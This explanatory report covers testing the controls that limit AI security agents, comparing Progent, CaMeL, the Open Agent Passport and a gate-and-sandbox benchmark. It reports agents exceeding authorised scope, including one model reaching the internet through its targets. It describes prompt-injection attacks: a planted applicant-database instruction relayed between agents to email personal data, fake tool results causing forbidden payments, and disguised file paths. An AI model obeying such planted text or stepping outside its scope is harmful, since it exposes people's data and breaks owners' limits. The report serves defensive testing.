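| Worker that will not stop | Runs a program that leaves its process group and keeps sending packets | The container software deletes the worker at second 580 | Container software: `worker_deleted, lifetime_reached` |

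Each refusal needs a reason code because a crash can look like a refusal. The tester can compare the code in the log with the expected one. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) uses such codes in the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking an agent's tool calls before they run.

Each test also needs to be paired with a similar request that the system should allow. Otherwise, a broker that refused everything would pass most of the tests in the table without revealing the fault.

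When two controls should stop the same action, the first can hide a fault in the second. If the broker refuses to scan 192.0.2.10, nobody learns whether the egress proxy would have dropped the packets. The tester should also send a packet to the decoy directly from the worker and look for `packet_dropped` in the proxy's log. The tester can also switch off worker deletion and check that the proxy closes the route at second 600.

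In the fourth test, 192.0.2.20 is a better choice than the excluded host because the owner permits scans of it but this job's capability doesn't include it. A component that checked the address only against the owner's list would let it through.

For a remediation job, the tester can replace the approved repair script with another file. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a way to catch changes to an approved request. A trusted gateway writes the complete request in a fixed form and computes an HMAC from it. The component that carries out the action recomputes the HMAC to detect any change, and also checks that the approval is recent and unused. For a script, the request has to include a hash of the file, or the HMAC would cover only the file's name.

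The tester should repeat the reuse test with both calls sent at the same moment. If the broker checks the quota for both before it counts either, both will run. The tester should also test a slow broker as well as a dead one. If the broker approves the scan after three seconds, the orchestrator has already treated the request as refused, but the proxy may have opened a route that nobody needs. The orchestrator should discard the late approval and have the broker cancel it.

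If the log disk is full, the broker can't record its refusal there, so it has to send the record to another machine. Uchibeke's implementation returns its decision before writing the log entry, which shortens the wait by about 9 milliseconds. An approved action could therefore run without a record if the write failed. The proxy needs the same full-disk test during a scan, and it should stop forwarding packets once it can't record them.

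### What a clean result proves

If a team runs 100 trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. A control that fails with probability p will get through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
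```

For 100 clean trials, the exact limit is 2.95%. The shortcut 3/n is known as the rule of three. Reducing the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and to 0.1% about 3,000.

Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks from a public contest against a payment agent protected by the Open Agent Passport. In 69,297 runs under policies that allowed only certain recipients, no payment reached a forbidden one. If every run were independent, the upper limit on the rate of forbidden payments would be 0.0043%. But the attacks came from only 790 contest sessions, so Uchibeke counts sessions instead, which gives a limit of 3/790, or 0.38%, almost 90 times higher. Counting sessions seems justified, because without the protection a single session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments.

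The problem is worse for a broker because most of its checks are deterministic. If the same request always gets the same answer, the team learns little more from sending it 100 times than from sending it once. It learns more by varying the request. It can request a range that contains 192.0.2.10, write the address in IPv6 form, put it last in a list of permitted hosts or use a hostname that resolves to it. Repetition is still useful for finding faults that depend on timing, such as any triggered by the two simultaneous calls.

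Even with varied trials, the percentage applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. An attacker who finds one notation that gets through can use it every time, so a single packet to the decoy should stop the release, even if every other trial went well.

After a repair, the team should rerun the whole set and check that the tests still work. In Jing's benchmark, a change to the software stopped one test from creating its intended fault. The measured share of faults that led to a safe refusal fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system itself was no worse. After Jing repaired the test, the figure returned to 87.5%, which means some faults still did not lead to a safe refusal.

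### A benchmark of 313 cases

Jing used the benchmark to test the whole system of gate, executor and auditor, which controls an agent on a Windows computer. The gate allows or refuses each proposed action, or asks for approval. The attacker in this test controls everything the agent requests but can't change the gate, the policy or the log.

| Cases | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Writing a file in the agent's workspace |
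| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Deleting a protected file |
| Disguised operations | 122 | Reaching a protected file through an unusual form of its path |
| Tampering after approval | 31 | Replacing an approved file before it runs |
| Faults | 32 | A missing policy or a log that the system can't write to |

Jing finalized the cases before testing any version of the system, then ran them against eight versions. The next table shows the five versions that are easiest to compare. Five of the 122 disguised commands couldn't run on any computer, so the attack figures are based on the other 117.

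| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution without checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Filter on the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Gate, executor and auditor | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus a check of each file just before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus the operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox alone caused the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%. A text filter misses a forbidden path written in a notation its rules don't cover, whereas the sandbox controls the file access itself, however the command writes the path. An egress proxy has the same advantage over a check on a scanner's arguments. The file check had no effect on disguised commands, but it raised the system's block rate for tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%.

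The 7.7% comes from a simplified simulation of the sandbox, so Jing also ran 94 of the attack commands against the real one. Of the 66 that properly tested it, five took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is largely a coincidence, because none of the five attacks that the simulation predicted would succeed was among the five that did. Three of the five only deleted files inside the agent's workspace. One deleted a file outside it, on a different disk volume, through a gap that the simulation didn't include.

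A direct comparison gives stronger evidence for the sandbox. Jing tried 88 commands with the real sandbox on and again with it off. Forty-five ran only when it was off, and none ran only when it was on.

The simulation wrongly refused six of 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. It had at first refused 11, but five of those were read-only operations that it had treated as writes. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. Jing traces the remaining six refusals to a temporary folder where the gate permits work but the sandbox does not. Making the two settings agree might prevent many of these refusals.

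Jing's main results also give the final version a false-allow rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. This rate is much higher than the 7.7%, but Jing counted an action as permitted whenever the gate asked for approval, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. A careful human approver would probably have stopped some of the 17.

The same rule affects a second experiment, in which three language models replaced the gate. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judged 150 cases five times, with an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. By Jing's count, they permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones. These figures include cases in which a model asked for approval, as instructed, so they describe an unsupervised agent and overstate the danger where a person answers the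 request. Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, the five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

Running the cases exposed four defects that design review had missed:

- An undefined variable made two types of request fail every time. The system turned the error into a refusal, so it appeared stricter than before. A permitted request of each type would have revealed the fault.
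- The log lost records when several programs wrote to it at once.
- The gate approved the description of an action without checking the file that would run. In two of seven attempts, a file swapped in after approval deleted a decoy. After the repair, none of the seven ran.
- An approval could still work after its first use. The log entry for the second use looked ordinary, so only an actual attempt at reuse exposed the problem. The system had blocked 77.8% of such attempts, and blocked all of them once Jing made approvals single-use.

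These defects are the best argument for acceptance tests, and they don't depend on the simulation. The percentages need more caution. Jing, the sole author, built both the system and its tests and published the results as a preprint without peer review. The tests used one computer and started from a ready-made action. They didn't include a port scanner, an egress proxy or a complete penetration test, so the 7.7% doesn't predict how a full security tool would perform.

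### What Progent, CaMeL and the Open Agent Passport cost

Progent checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes the list from the user's task and revises it during the work. A logic solver compares each revision with the previous list. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, and any that add permissions need approval.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in everyday tasks such as email and banking, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. These tests simulated a careless user who approved every request for more access. When a careful person reviewed the lists instead, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, so the reviewer's workload would be modest.

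Shi and colleagues report that they achieved this while keeping the agents about as useful as before. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a utility for Progent of 93.7% on one benchmark but 69.2% on another. How much utility an agent loses may therefore depend heavily on how well the list of permitted calls fits the task.

CaMeL hides untrusted text from the model that makes the plan. That model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, while a second model reads web pages, emails and tool output but can't use any tools. For the port scan, the first model would have to write "scan these hosts, then list the open ports" before any host replied, so a hostile banner couldn't add a step. CaMeL would be a much worse fit for a penetration test, where the next step often depends on the last result.

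Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five language models in systems where one agent delegates to others. One of the researchers also helped create CaMeL. The share of professional tasks the agents completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In a separate test, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

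All the remaining attacks crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration of this weakness, an attacker hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent copied the text into its request to a second agent, which treated it as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues then built a version that sends instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack in their tests succeeded against it. A security tool that divides its reasoning among several agents would need the same separation.

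Low attack success can also mean that the agent did very little. *MetaPermit* (2026), which describes another competing system, reports that in many of CaMeL's runs on one language model, the agent retrieved some information and then stopped, so both the attack and the user's task failed. *Agent-Sentry* reports a utility of 31.0% for CaMeL and an average time per run of 26.6 seconds, compared with 4.26 seconds for Progent.

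The Open Agent Passport resembles the policy broker most closely, because a fixed policy decides on each tool call. In the contest, people tried to talk a banking agent into making payments. Uchibeke first reported that 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive policy and none of 879 under a strict one. The permissive policy allowed payments to anyone, but the strict one allowed none, which weakens the comparison because no attack could have succeeded under it.

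The later replay is more informative because its main results come from policies that allow some payments and forbid others. Without the policy check, 140 of 76,842 runs across 14 models paid a forbidden recipient (about 0.2%). With the check, none of 69,297 runs did, and 25,370 of them still made a permitted payment. In 112 of the 140 failures, the attacker had typed a fake result from the tool that verifies recipients, and the model acted as if the verification had happened. The fake result didn't affect the policy check, which compared the actual recipient with the list.

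Uchibeke didn't test ordinary customers' requests, so how much the Open Agent Passport reduces utility is unknown. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the passport.

### The case for a broad-access agent

None of these experiments compares broad access with per-job permissions on a penetration test. A fair comparison would give both designs the same model, targets and time, then count the weaknesses found, packets sent out of scope, wrong refusals and hours of human attention. Without those results, the choice depends partly on judgment, and broad access has several advantages.

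A broad-access agent is much less work to build. It needs a model, some tools and a prompt, while the per-job design also needs a broker, a proxy, typed functions, several logs and a policy for each kind of task. Even a small control layer can contain serious mistakes, as Jing's did in 1,635 lines of code with 17 policy rules. Somebody also has to write the policies correctly. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers reviewed assumed an honest policy author, and that none dealt with errors in the policy itself.

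A broad-access agent is also refused less often. Ma and Schmid report that their own system reduced normal task completion on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 60.8%. Wrong refusals can add up over a long job, so if a penetration test had ten steps and the system had an 11.1% chance of wrongly refusing each one, only about 31% of tests would finish without a wrong refusal. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats the refusals as independent and gives the agent no other route. Delay matters much less, since CapSeal added well under a millisecond to each call and the Open Agent Passport's median decision takes 53 milliseconds.

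Letting the agent explore more freely makes the test more realistic, because an intruder who finds a password tries it at once. An agent that has to stop and ask for permission may never discover that three minor weaknesses combine into a serious one. A per-job system can produce a reassuring report because it blocked the step that would have exposed the problem, so its reports should list the steps it blocked.

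Better models are another argument for broad access. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added protection, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed. In the twelve-tool audit, strong models ran the attacker's program in nearly every trial. Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. One study in Rashidi's review measured harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

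These advantages apply only within the scope the owner authorised. If the owner authorised 40 hosts, the agent may test only those 40 under either design. The case for broad access therefore depends on what happens when the agent misjudges that scope.

### When broad access is defensible

In a disposable lab, such a mistake can do little damage. The team owns every machine and can rebuild it, and the lab contains no real passwords or customer data. Neither the worker nor the targets can connect to anything outside the lab. It is easy to forget to block the targets' access, and one of Anthropic's models reached the internet through its targets.

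The agent's model can break this isolation. If a company hosts the model, the orchestrator needs an internet connection and an API key. The team can either run a model inside the lab or keep the orchestrator outside and let only commands and results pass between the orchestrator and the lab. An orchestrator outside the lab has to treat those results as hostile, so the usual rules for handling a worker's output still apply.

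Before giving an agent broad access, the team should test whether traffic can leave the lab. A tester tries to reach a team-owned outside machine from the worker and from each target, using IPv4, IPv6 and name lookup. Afterwards, the team should delete the agent's memory along with the machines, so that the agent doesn't carry a planted note into a real engagement.

The table assumes that a per-job system has passed its acceptance tests. Until it has, it belongs in the lab too.

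| Situation | Design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable lab with no outside route | Broad access inside the lab | The worst likely result is a rebuild |
| Lab with internet access | One capability per job, with an egress proxy around the workers and the targets | A mistaken target may belong to a stranger |
| Port scan of a live network | One capability per job | The team knows every target in advance, so the limits cost little |
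| Penetration test of a live network | One capability per job, drawn from a long list that the owner approves beforehand | Wrong refusals are costly, but an attack on the wrong machine is worse |
| Repairs to live servers | One capability per job, with human approval for each change | A single call can do lasting harm |
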